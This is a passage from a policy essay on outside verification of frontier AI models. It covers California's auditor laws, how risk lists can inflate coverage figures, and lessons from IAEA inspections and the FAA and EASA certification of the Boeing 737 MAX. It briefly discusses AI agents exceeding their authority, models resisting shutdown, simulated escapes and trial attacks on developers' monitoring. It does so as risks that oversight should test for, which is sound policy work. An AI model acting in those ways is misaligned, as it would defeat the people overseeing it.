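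These are good reasons to keep the official list short and revise it often. They are weaker reasons to have no list, because a legislature can name a danger without designing the test for it. The three states have in effect done this by defining catastrophic risk, but they did not require an outsider to test for each danger in the definition.

The Chamber's preferred route would also be slow. Standards that specialists develop "over many years" would probably suit bridges better than frontier models, because developers may release several versions of a model in one summer.

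### California's rules on who may verify

California has started by regulating the verifiers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to the text published by CalMatters, SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore misleading.

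Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Each audit report must state its scope, objectives and limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The rule on scope and limitations is modest, but it would help with a problem that the system cards illustrate, because readers could at least find out what the auditors had agreed to examine.

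SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization, which the state's Government Operations Agency has recognized as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Newsom later ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, ahead of the original deadline of January 2028.

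The legislature narrowed SB 813 considerably before passing it. A version from the summer would have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. An earlier draft also defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final law, the audit instead examines a company's procedures, meaning the "internal controls, processes, or systems" the company needs to comply with state law.

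A developer that hires a verifier under SB 813 may benefit in court, where the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. But because hiring one is voluntary, the developer has strong bargaining power over the audit's scope. Even a verifier with excellent methods for testing loss of control cannot use them on Heron unless Heron's developer agrees.

Regulating auditors before requiring audits makes some sense. Several California bills, on subjects from health care to companion chatbots, lost their audit requirements in later drafts. In a letter about AB 1405, industry groups complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both standards and resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. If the committee is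 right, the new laws remove part of that obstacle. But its conclusion may be too generous to the industry groups, because the California Chamber of Commerce, which signed the letter, then opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Nine days after he signed the two laws, Newsom ordered his agencies to consider tougher ones. He asked whether frontier developers should have verifiers on site, and whether outsiders should have to verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it prepared with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

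The recommendations are not law. They bind nobody until the legislature acts on them, and legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

The announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. If California adopted the proposal, developers would no longer control the standards used to judge their models. Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. This would be a large change from existing laws, under which most public reporting begins when a developer releases a model. An evaluator could examine a version of Heron that only the developer's staff used, before anyone had decided to release it.

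Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on a report by the Anadolu news agency. This division of labour partly answers the Chamber of Commerce, because officials would need to know only which dangers require testing and what results are acceptable, not how to test a model for each danger.

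It also gives the verifier considerable power over the scope. Under a standard such as "the developer can contain a model that resists shutdown", one verifier might run a week of simulated escapes and another might read a policy document. Given the choice, many developers would prefer the second verifier. The report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, as described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

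The report would expand the current list of dangers to include recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice. Otherwise the report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job loss or harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for those harms later.

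The proposals' prospects are uncertain. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that does not include outside testing. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, and Newsom's announcement contrasts the state's plan with what it describes as a mostly voluntary approach in Washington.

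A voluntary assessment can cover more than the three states' laws now require, as METR's assessment of four companies did, but the developer can decline any part of it. If a state required testing for a list of dangers, developers could not decline those tests, and voluntary work could continue on other dangers.

The table compares the American laws and proposals. The last two rows are not law.

| Regime | Who is covered | What outsiders must check | Risks | When | Who sets the scope |
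|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing; developers describe their use of third parties | Catastrophic risks, as the law defines them | Report due by each release; framework reviewed yearly | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing; developers describe their use of third parties | Nearly the same as California | From 1 January 2027 | The developer |
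| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor hired by the developer checks compliance with section 10 and assesses internal controls | Same as California, through the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 | The state fixes the subjects; the developer sets thresholds and tests |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Nothing, unless a developer volunteers; covered audits examine internal controls | Depends on the audit | Verifier criteria due May 2027; registration compulsory from 2029 | The developer and auditor, by agreement |
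| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Large frontier developers | A federally licensed verifier checks compliance and the adequacy of the framework | Those in the framework, plus any gaps the verifier finds | Twice a year, with continuing assessment | The developer first, subject to the verifier's judgement |
| California recommendations (November 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Licensed verifiers test against state standards | Catastrophic risks, including self-improvement | Throughout training, development and deployment | The state, with verifiers designing the tests |

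## Listing the risks that coverage is measured against

A coverage figure is the share of a model's listed risks that outside tests address. Whoever writes the list can raise or lower the figure without changing the tests.

Model X, a second invented frontier model, has a list of eight risks. The weights in the table add up to 100 and show each risk's share of the total expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. All the numbers are made up.

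| Risk from Model X | Weight | Depth of outside testing | Weight × depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 25 | Half | 12.5 |
| Cyber misuse | 20 | Full | 20 |
| Agents exceeding their authority inside the company | 20 | None | 0 |
| Agents exceeding their authority after release | 10 | None | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 10 | None | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 5 | None | 0 |
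| Mass manipulation | 5 | None | 0 |
| Unlisted risks | 5 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 32.5 |

Outsiders tested two of the eight risks, so coverage by item is 25 per cent. Those two carry 45 of the 100 points, so coverage by weight is 45 per cent. But the outsiders did only half the work that a thorough test of biological and chemical misuse needs, so that risk counts for 12.5 points instead of 25, and coverage by weight and depth is 32.5 per cent.

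Agents used inside the company have twice the weight of the same agents after release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) gives reasons for taking internal use this seriously. The most advanced systems are used first inside the company that built them, and some may never be released. The paper concedes that little is publicly known about internal use, but the attack on Hugging Face has since made the worry look well founded.

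If the developer deletes the six risks that no outsider tests, coverage by item and by weight both rise to 100 per cent, and coverage by weight and depth rises to 72 per cent, even though the testing hasn't changed. Deleting only the entry for agents inside the company would be less obvious, and would raise coverage by weight and depth from 32.5 to about 41 per cent. Coverage by item is even easier to inflate. If the developer splits cyber misuse into three entries in the original list, outsiders are testing four risks out of ten, or 40 per cent.

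### What Iraq left off its list

Nuclear inspectors had this problem for decades, because the countries they inspected supplied the list of what to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, each such country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. A declaration is *correct* if the declared items are as described, and *complete* if the country has left nothing out.

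The IAEA had the right to check both. When governments negotiated the standard agreement, they rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material a country had declared. But inspectors spent the next 20 years mostly checking declared material at declared facilities.

At Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, IAEA inspectors visited two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. In *First UNSCR 687 inspection in Iraq*, an interview by the American national laboratory PNNL, Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the Gulf War, recalls that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid what lay behind them. Inspectors came in April and November, so Iraq could put even the inspected buildings to other uses in between.

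In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and sent the IAEA to check. Iraq's first declaration denied that it had any weapons-usable material. Inspectors first looked for a suspected programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed an electricity supply too large for such a factory. Manhattan Project veterans recognized from photographs that it was a plant for separating uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had long since abandoned. Inspectors later chased down a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment away from a military camp.

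In July, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Thorne, who led one of the inspections, concluded that inspectors should not discount any possibility, however outdated the technology seems.

Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames an assumption shared by governments that a country that had signed the treaty would keep to it. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but he also concedes, in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, that the agency could have found clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges in public sources from the late 1980s. Such research would have revealed only part of the programme, because Iraq sought centrifuge parts abroad but developed the magnets almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside the project seems to have known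 about them.

### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. The country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed to have separated all of it in one operation in 1990, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, but laboratory analysis suggested several operations. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in a briefing (IAEA, 1993) that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match. The mismatch implied that there was waste inspectors had not seen and plutonium North Korea had not declared.

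Satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores. At one, landscaping had buried the lower storey of a building, and at the other somebody had covered the ground with earth and planted trees. On 9 February 1993, Blix requested a "special inspection", which goes beyond routine visits. The agency had never before tried to carry one out at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, insisting that both sites were military, and announced the following month that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its agreement. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), which covers events into January 2003, reports that the agency had never managed to verify that first declaration.

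The inspectors detected the omission without seeing the hidden sites because two things North Korea had declared should have matched but didn't. They never got the access they needed to learn how much plutonium was missing.

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave inspectors better tools for finding omissions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), a country that accepts it must disclose every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. The country must also disclose related research, even if it involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of equipment. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work.

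Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for a site inspectors already visited, but less plausible for places they had no reason to suspect. Baute also warns that the Protocol does not give access "anytime, anywhere", although the press sometimes reports that it does.

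The Protocol also affects what the IAEA is willing to conclude. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it concluded this only about the material they had declared. An AI evaluator could do the same by reporting "we found no unacceptable danger among the listed risks" separately from "we searched for other risks and found none". A developer that had allowed only the listed tests could not advertise the broader conclusion.

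An AI developer's list can omit a system or a kind of harm, and the nuclear case is a better guide to the first problem than to the second. An omitted system, such as an internal research model with wide permissions, resembles an undeclared building, and cross-checks like the one that exposed North Korea might help. For example, an inspector could compare the computing power a developer bought with the training runs it declared. A kind of harm may be missing because nobody has thought of it. The IAEA always knew which harm it was trying to prevent, and it knew that any bomb would need uranium or plutonium. AI evaluators have no such material to trace, so their lists are likely to remain less complete than a nuclear inventory.

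### The risk lists in use

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks share only the categories of chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. Neither has a category for manipulation. Anthropic's has none for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models for hacking ability.

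The table applies each list to Model X, with the same invented weights and two outside tests. The matching is rough. Both kinds of agents exceeding their authority count as loss of control or misalignment, and automated AI research falls under loss of control in the Code.

| List | Model X risks that it includes | Their total weight | Coverage by weight and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X's own list | All eight | 100 | 32.5% |
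| EU Code's four named risks | Biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse, agents inside and after release, automated AI research, manipulation | 85 | 38% |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse, automated AI research | 50 | 65% |
| Anthropic's framework | Biological and chemical misuse, automated AI research, agents inside and after release | 60 | 21% |

The same work can score 65 per cent coverage against one respectable list of risks and 21 per cent against another, so a coverage figure is hardly worth publishing without its list. Neither figure measures how well outsiders cover either company's real models.

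*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria for good risk management, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

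Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods.

Some of the lowest scores were for committing to a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet, on which all 12 companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent. One such process is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed set of dangers in mind. Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company, indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a deliberate search for new categories of risk.

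Meta is a partial exception. On separate criteria about monitoring after release, it scored 50 per cent for periodic exercises to identify new threats and 75 per cent for its readiness to add new areas of risk. But its process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a lesser but still serious danger might go unnoticed.

The companies also gave poor reasons for what they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on explaining why they had excluded a risk. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, among them that it be plausible, severe and measurable. I worry less about requiring risks to be measurable when designing tests than when writing a list, since a danger that nobody can yet measure would never get onto the list. Cohere rejected the risk of models acting on their own partly because research on it was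 methodologically immature. That would justify giving the risk a low weight, or funding better research, but it is a weak reason to give it no weight.

The study graded written promises, not conduct, so a company that searches diligently for unknown risks without promising to would score zero. It used a version of Anthropic's framework that has since been replaced. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a group that had helped to write G42's framework, and G42 came third. Even so, the finding on unknown risks doesn't depend on fine judgements, because none of the 12 came close to a passing mark.

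### Who should set the weights

The weights for a list like Model X's would have to come from judgement, and informed people would disagree about them. None of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risks, and there have been too few serious accidents to estimate them from experience. The next table changes Model X's weights and keeps the testing the same. In each case, the weights not mentioned shrink or grow in proportion so that the total stays at 100.

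| Weighting | Coverage by weight and depth |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 32.5% |
| All eight risks equal | 19% |
| Unlisted risks 30 instead of 5 | 24% |
| Agents inside the company 40 instead of 20 | 24% |
| Biological and chemical misuse 40, cyber misuse 30 | 50% |

The decimal in 32.5 per cent is false precision. The broader finding, that outsiders examine less than half of the risk, is more robust. Overturning it would require giving the two tested risks more than 69 of the 100 points, instead of the original 45, while keeping the proportion between them the same.

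Rough weights can also be enough to decide what to test next. Completing the half-finished biological and chemical test would add half of that risk's weight to the total, or 12.5 points. Fully testing agents inside the company would add that risk's full weight, or 20 points. If the two jobs cost the same, testing the agents is better unless biological and chemical misuse is more than twice as dangerous as the agents. Experts might well agree on whether it is, even if they could never agree on eight exact weights.

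The developer should supply evidence for the weights, because it knows its model best. It should not set them, since it could raise its coverage by giving a low weight to whatever outsiders don't test. Evaluators should not set them either, because a firm that specializes in biology gains business if biology carries more weight, and one with spare staff gains from any new item on the list. The remaining candidate is a public body, which may be slow and less expert but does not profit from the result. It could take evidence from both sides, publish its weights with reasons, and give a range where experts disagree. Coverage would then also be a range, such as 19 to 50 per cent for Model X, which is less satisfying than a single figure but represents the disagreement more honestly.

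Developers should be free to add risks to the list, but not to set their weights. Suppose Model X's developer added a trivial risk, gave it 20 points and paid an outsider to test it fully. Coverage would rise from 32.5 per cent to about 44 per cent (52.5 of 120 points). A public body could prevent this by accepting the new entry but giving it a weight close to zero.

The five points for unlisted risks are the hardest to defend, because nobody can estimate the size of an unidentified risk. A zero would be worse, since it would imply that the list is complete. The entry also gives evaluators a reason to work without a checklist some of the time, as the inspectors at Tarmiya did when they wondered why a transformer factory needed so much electricity.

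## Deciding which safety findings a developer may make itself

Outside evaluators are too few to examine every risk on a list like Model X's in full, so a developer's own staff will have to settle some safety questions. Aviation regulators have a similar shortage, so they let manufacturers' employees make many of the official safety findings under written rules. The American rules failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

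### How the FAA delegates a finding

In the United States, a manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft meets the safety regulations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to find that it does. The FAA can delegate this finding to someone outside the agency. The delegate may be an individual engineer, including one employed by the manufacturer. A company can also hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which covers a unit of its staff. Boeing has had one since 2009, and by early 2020 its unit had about 1,400 members.

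Boeing appoints the unit's members under FAA guidelines and pays their salaries, but when they make a finding they represent the FAA and are supposed to judge independently of their employer. An FAA team supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years. The agency relies heavily on people in this role. In 2020 it had about 7,500 of them across the industry, compared with some 1,340 employees in its own certification service. Delegated engineers also tend to know new technology better than officials who left industry years ago.

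The FAA and the manufacturer divide the findings as follows:

1. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design complies.
2. The FAA reviews the plans and considers how dangerous an undetected failure to comply would be, and how far it trusts the manufacturer's procedures.
3. The FAA retains the findings under some plans and delegates the rest.
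4. As the project goes on and the FAA becomes more comfortable with the design, it usually delegates more.

The FAA must make a few decisions itself, including those on exemptions from the rules, approval of unproven technology, and "special conditions", the extra requirements it writes when a novel feature falls outside existing regulations. It has wide discretion over whether to delegate other decisions.

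### How the finding on MCAS stayed with Boeing

In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as an amendment to an earlier 737's certificate, so the FAA focused on what had changed. Boeing listed 12 significant changes, such as more powerful engines. One entry, "system revisions", included new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing judged that a mistaken MCAS activation would be less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction that pilots already train for. That judgement assumed the pilots would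 recognize the problem and respond correctly.

The FAA initially retained 58 of the 93 detailed certification plans and delegated the other 38 per cent. By 2016 it had delegated 87 per cent, including the flight-control and stabilizer plans that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The two percentages come from separate counts that may not cover exactly the same plans, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference.

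During certification, Boeing also significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the plane's nose under certain conditions, but it did not submit certification documents about the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, while certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training said they did not.

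The FAA did not take back the finding after the design changed because it had no reliable way to connect the change to the finding. The officials who could have taken it back apparently didn't know about the change. US regulations did not require Boeing to report its design assumptions, although manufacturers usually shared the critical ones. Each plan also covered a whole system, so it could stay delegated even as one function of that system became much more dangerous.

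In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, false readings triggered it four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The DOT Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

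### Whether delegation caused the failure

In the House report, Democratic staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of transparency and its influence over the FAA, as well as the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight." Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their leaders had already argued, in a statement AJOT published as *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined.

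Republicans and House Democrats agreed that the Boeing 737 MAX had gone through the normal certification process. Republicans thought this suggested that the fault lay in people's assumptions. House Democrats argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice, the regulatory system was broken.

We can test the two explanations by supposing that the FAA had retained the finding on MCAS but received the same documents. Its engineers would have assessed the earlier, weaker version and probably approved it. The FAA did review MCAS as part of the flight-control system, and it accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Retaining the finding would have done little good without up-to-date information.

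But poor information cannot be the whole explanation, because Boeing had the information. If the engineers in its delegated unit knew how powerful MCAS had become, they either accepted the old assumptions or felt unable to challenge them. If they didn't know, delegating the finding to people close to the design had lost its main advantage. The inspector general was concerned about undue pressure on the unit. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing did not listen to engineers with specialist knowledge during the certification of the MAX and the 787. Their accounts are one-sided but consistent with the inspector general's concern.

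Delegation also made the gap in the FAA's information more likely. An official who had to sign the finding would have had a strong reason to ask for the latest design, while one who had delegated the plan could reasonably assume that somebody else was asking. The evidence therefore suggests that poor information was the direct cause, and that delegation was one reason nobody at the FAA noticed the problem. The certification engineers had an interest in saying that nobody had told them, but the evidence that Boeing failed to submit the documents doesn't depend on their word.

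The 87 per cent figure is weaker evidence against delegation than it looks, because it gives a critical flight control the same weight as a minor fitting. The FAA could have delegated 87 per cent of the plans fairly safely if it had kept every new function that could crash the aircraft, and it could have kept half of the plans and still missed MCAS.

### Reforms after the crashes

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limits the FAA's freedom to delegate findings on critical features, including novel ones. In 2021 Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was still pressing the agency to implement the act without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

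The FAA has also used technical advisory boards to give projects a second review. According to a description reproduced by Union College, a board looks for new features whose failure could be catastrophic, and checks whether the right FAA offices took part and whether specialists examined all the major issues. On the MAX, the relevant offices did not all have the same information. The FAA formed one board for the MAX's recertification and another for the Boeing 777X.

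In September 2022, the FAA also began requiring companies to investigate every allegation that a manager had interfered with delegated staff and to report the results. These employees may speak to FAA officials at any time. Such protections make it easier to object, but an employee must still be willing to challenge the company that pays them.

The inspector general made 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit. The FAA agreed with all of them but planned to complete 13 no earlier than the end of 2022, and some as late as the end of 2025. The auditors doubted that the FAA's supervision of Boeing's unit could identify future high-risk problems. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that they wanted the agency to base this supervision on risk.

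The most visible sanction concerned a different kind of finding, the airworthiness certificate, which confirms at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* reports that Boeing had to meet several conditions to regain the authority for the MAX, including showing that its quality control was fully functional and its delivery processes were stable. Checking each aircraft before certification can catch production faults, but it would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the approved design.

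Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It returned the authority to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

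Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing could be trusted, because it allowed direct comparison on the same production lines. But the test was not blind, since Boeing knew whose week it was and that the results would decide whether it got its authority back. The FAA's announcement gives no comparative figures, and comparable quality during a trial does not guarantee the same quality later. The agency has kept the right to inspect and audit production.

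### The European rule for dividing the work

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more explicit method. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, which include the agency's rule on its "level of involvement" and guidance on applying it, a manufacturer divides its certification programme into groups of related tests and data. It then proposes how closely EASA should check each group, and EASA decides. The decision depends on four criteria:

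- **Novelty.** A group is novel if the technology, its use or the method of testing is new to the industry, the applicant or EASA's specialists. It can also be novel because the company has failed to pass on its know-how internally.
- **Complexity.** A group is complex if, for example, the results need a lot of interpretation or an analysis is sensitive to its assumptions.
- **Criticality.** A group is critical if, for example, it covers a system whose failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic event.
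- **The applicant's record.** EASA rates the company's performance as high, medium, or low or unknown, using its audits and the company's earlier projects.

EASA first uses novelty, complexity and the company's record to estimate how likely the company is to have missed a failure to comply. It then combines that likelihood with criticality to assign one of four risk classes. In a non-binding memorandum, EASA (2024) puts both steps into a single grid, which the next table rearranges. In each cell, the first number is the class for a non-critical group and the second is the class for a critical group.

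| The group of tests and data is | High record | Medium record | Low or unknown record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither novel nor complex | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Novel or complex, but not both | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Both novel and complex | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

The class then guides how much verification EASA does. In class 1, it leaves verification to the company. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests. In class 4, it also interprets results in detail and takes part in a large number of tests.

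In *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*, EASA told manufacturers and others who had commented on a draft that it had deliberately kept the process simple and had not given novelty or complexity separate weights. The loss of precision seems worth it, because a company can argue indefinitely over whether novelty should count for 0.3 or 0.4 but has less room to argue over a yes-or-no answer.

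A company with a good record can earn more freedom to certify its own work, within limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) allows approved companies to certify some major changes themselves, but only if the changes have limited novelty and the company has performed well on similar changes with the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) involved. A good record on cabin fittings therefore does not qualify a company to certify its own flight controls.

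EASA also retains certain work whatever the risk class. For example, it is always involved when a manufacturer uses a flight or simulator test to classify the severity of a failure that affects the aircraft's handling. The safety case for MCAS depended on a judgement of this kind. EASA may review any compliance data, even for a group it has not retained, and it samples a company's project files during routine surveillance.

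The division of work between the manufacturer and EASA can change after it is set. The manufacturer must report any difficulty or event that may require EASA to change its involvement, and EASA must revise its decision about that involvement when new information appreciably affects the risk.

If EASA had applied these criteria to MCAS, it would have had to treat the system as critical, because its memorandum counts changes to flight-control functions as critical. MCAS would also have counted as novel, because it was a new function. If the specialists had judged it complex, a company whose record was rated high would have been in class 3, and one rated medium in class 4. If they had judged it simple, the company rated high would have been in class 2, and EASA might have reviewed too little data to find the problem. The duty to report changes would have helped only if the manufacturer had obeyed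 it. EASA adopted the rule in 2019, so nobody can say how it would have worked on the MAX.

### Which findings on Model X to retain

The European method can be applied to the eight risks on Model X's list. Suppose that outsiders have checked the developer's earlier work on biological, chemical and cyber misuse and mostly agreed with it, and that ordinary security audits have found its defences against theft adequate. The developer then has a medium record on those three risks and an unknown record on the others. The classifications in the table, like the weights, are invented, and they treat all seven named risks as critical.

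| Risk (weight) | Novel | Complex | Record | Class | What the outside body retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse (25) | No | Yes | Medium | 3 | The conclusion on how far the model helps a real attacker |
| Cyber misuse (20) | No | Yes | Medium | 3 | The conclusion on attacks against defended targets |
| Agents exceeding their authority inside the company (20) | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 4 | The whole finding, including trial attacks on the company's monitoring |
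| Agents exceeding their authority after release (10) | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 4 | The whole finding, again whenever agents gain tools or permissions |
| Theft of the model (10) | No | Yes | Medium | 3 | Trial break-ins and the conclusion drawn from them |
| Automated AI research (5) | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 4 | The whole finding, with outsiders watching tests that need the company's own code |
| Mass manipulation (5) | No | Yes | Unknown | 4 | The whole finding, unless evidence shows the risk is not critical |
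| Unlisted risks (5) | Not classifiable | | | None | An open-ended search |

The outsiders in the example have been testing in the wrong places. They examined two class 3 risks and none of the class 4 risks, which carry 40 of the 100 points. They tested cyber misuse in full, although for a class 3 risk they could have reviewed the developer's data and joined some of its tests instead. They could have spent some of the time this saved on testing the agents inside the company.

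A risk's class, unlike its weight, reflects how easily a wrong finding could go unnoticed and how much it would matter. Automated AI research has a weight of only 5, but it is in class 4 because the tests are new, the results are hard to interpret and nobody has checked the developer's work. A heavily weighted risk could be fairly safe to leave to the developer if the tests were routine and the developer had a long record of getting them right.

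Mass manipulation is in class 4 partly because nobody is sure how severe it could be. EASA's memorandum has a similar rule for some features that affect how an aircraft flies. If the company still has to run tests to find out whether a feature is critical, EASA treats it as critical until the tests are done. Placing manipulation in class 4 gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence, since showing that it is not critical would move it to class 3.

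A developer can still make many findings itself about a class 3 risk. For biological misuse, its staff could determine themselves that Model X scores no higher than its predecessor on a standard test of laboratory knowledge. That test is neither novel nor complex, so with a medium record it would be in class 2. Outsiders would spot-check the result and would still answer the harder question of whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

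Dividing the work this finely lets the developer hide risks. It could split a new danger into familiar pieces that each look safe to delegate, or put a new function inside a broad entry, as happened in the MAX listing. Outsiders should therefore approve the divisions as well as the classes. EASA requires applicants to show that their groups cover every requirement, but this alone does not prevent a misleading division.

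The developer's record affects the result more than any other criterion. If the record were unknown for every risk, all seven named risks would be in class 4, and outsiders would have to take part in most of the testing. If the record were high for every risk, four would fall to class 2, but agents inside the company, agents after release and automated AI research would fall only to class 3. Even an excellent developer would therefore face substantial checking of these three risks, which are novel, complex and critical.

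Frontier developers could build a record by letting outsiders repeat a sample of their tests. They could also adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by having their staff and outsiders take turns testing successive versions of a model and compare what they find. A good record on biological misuse should give a developer more freedom in that area, but not with its internal agents.

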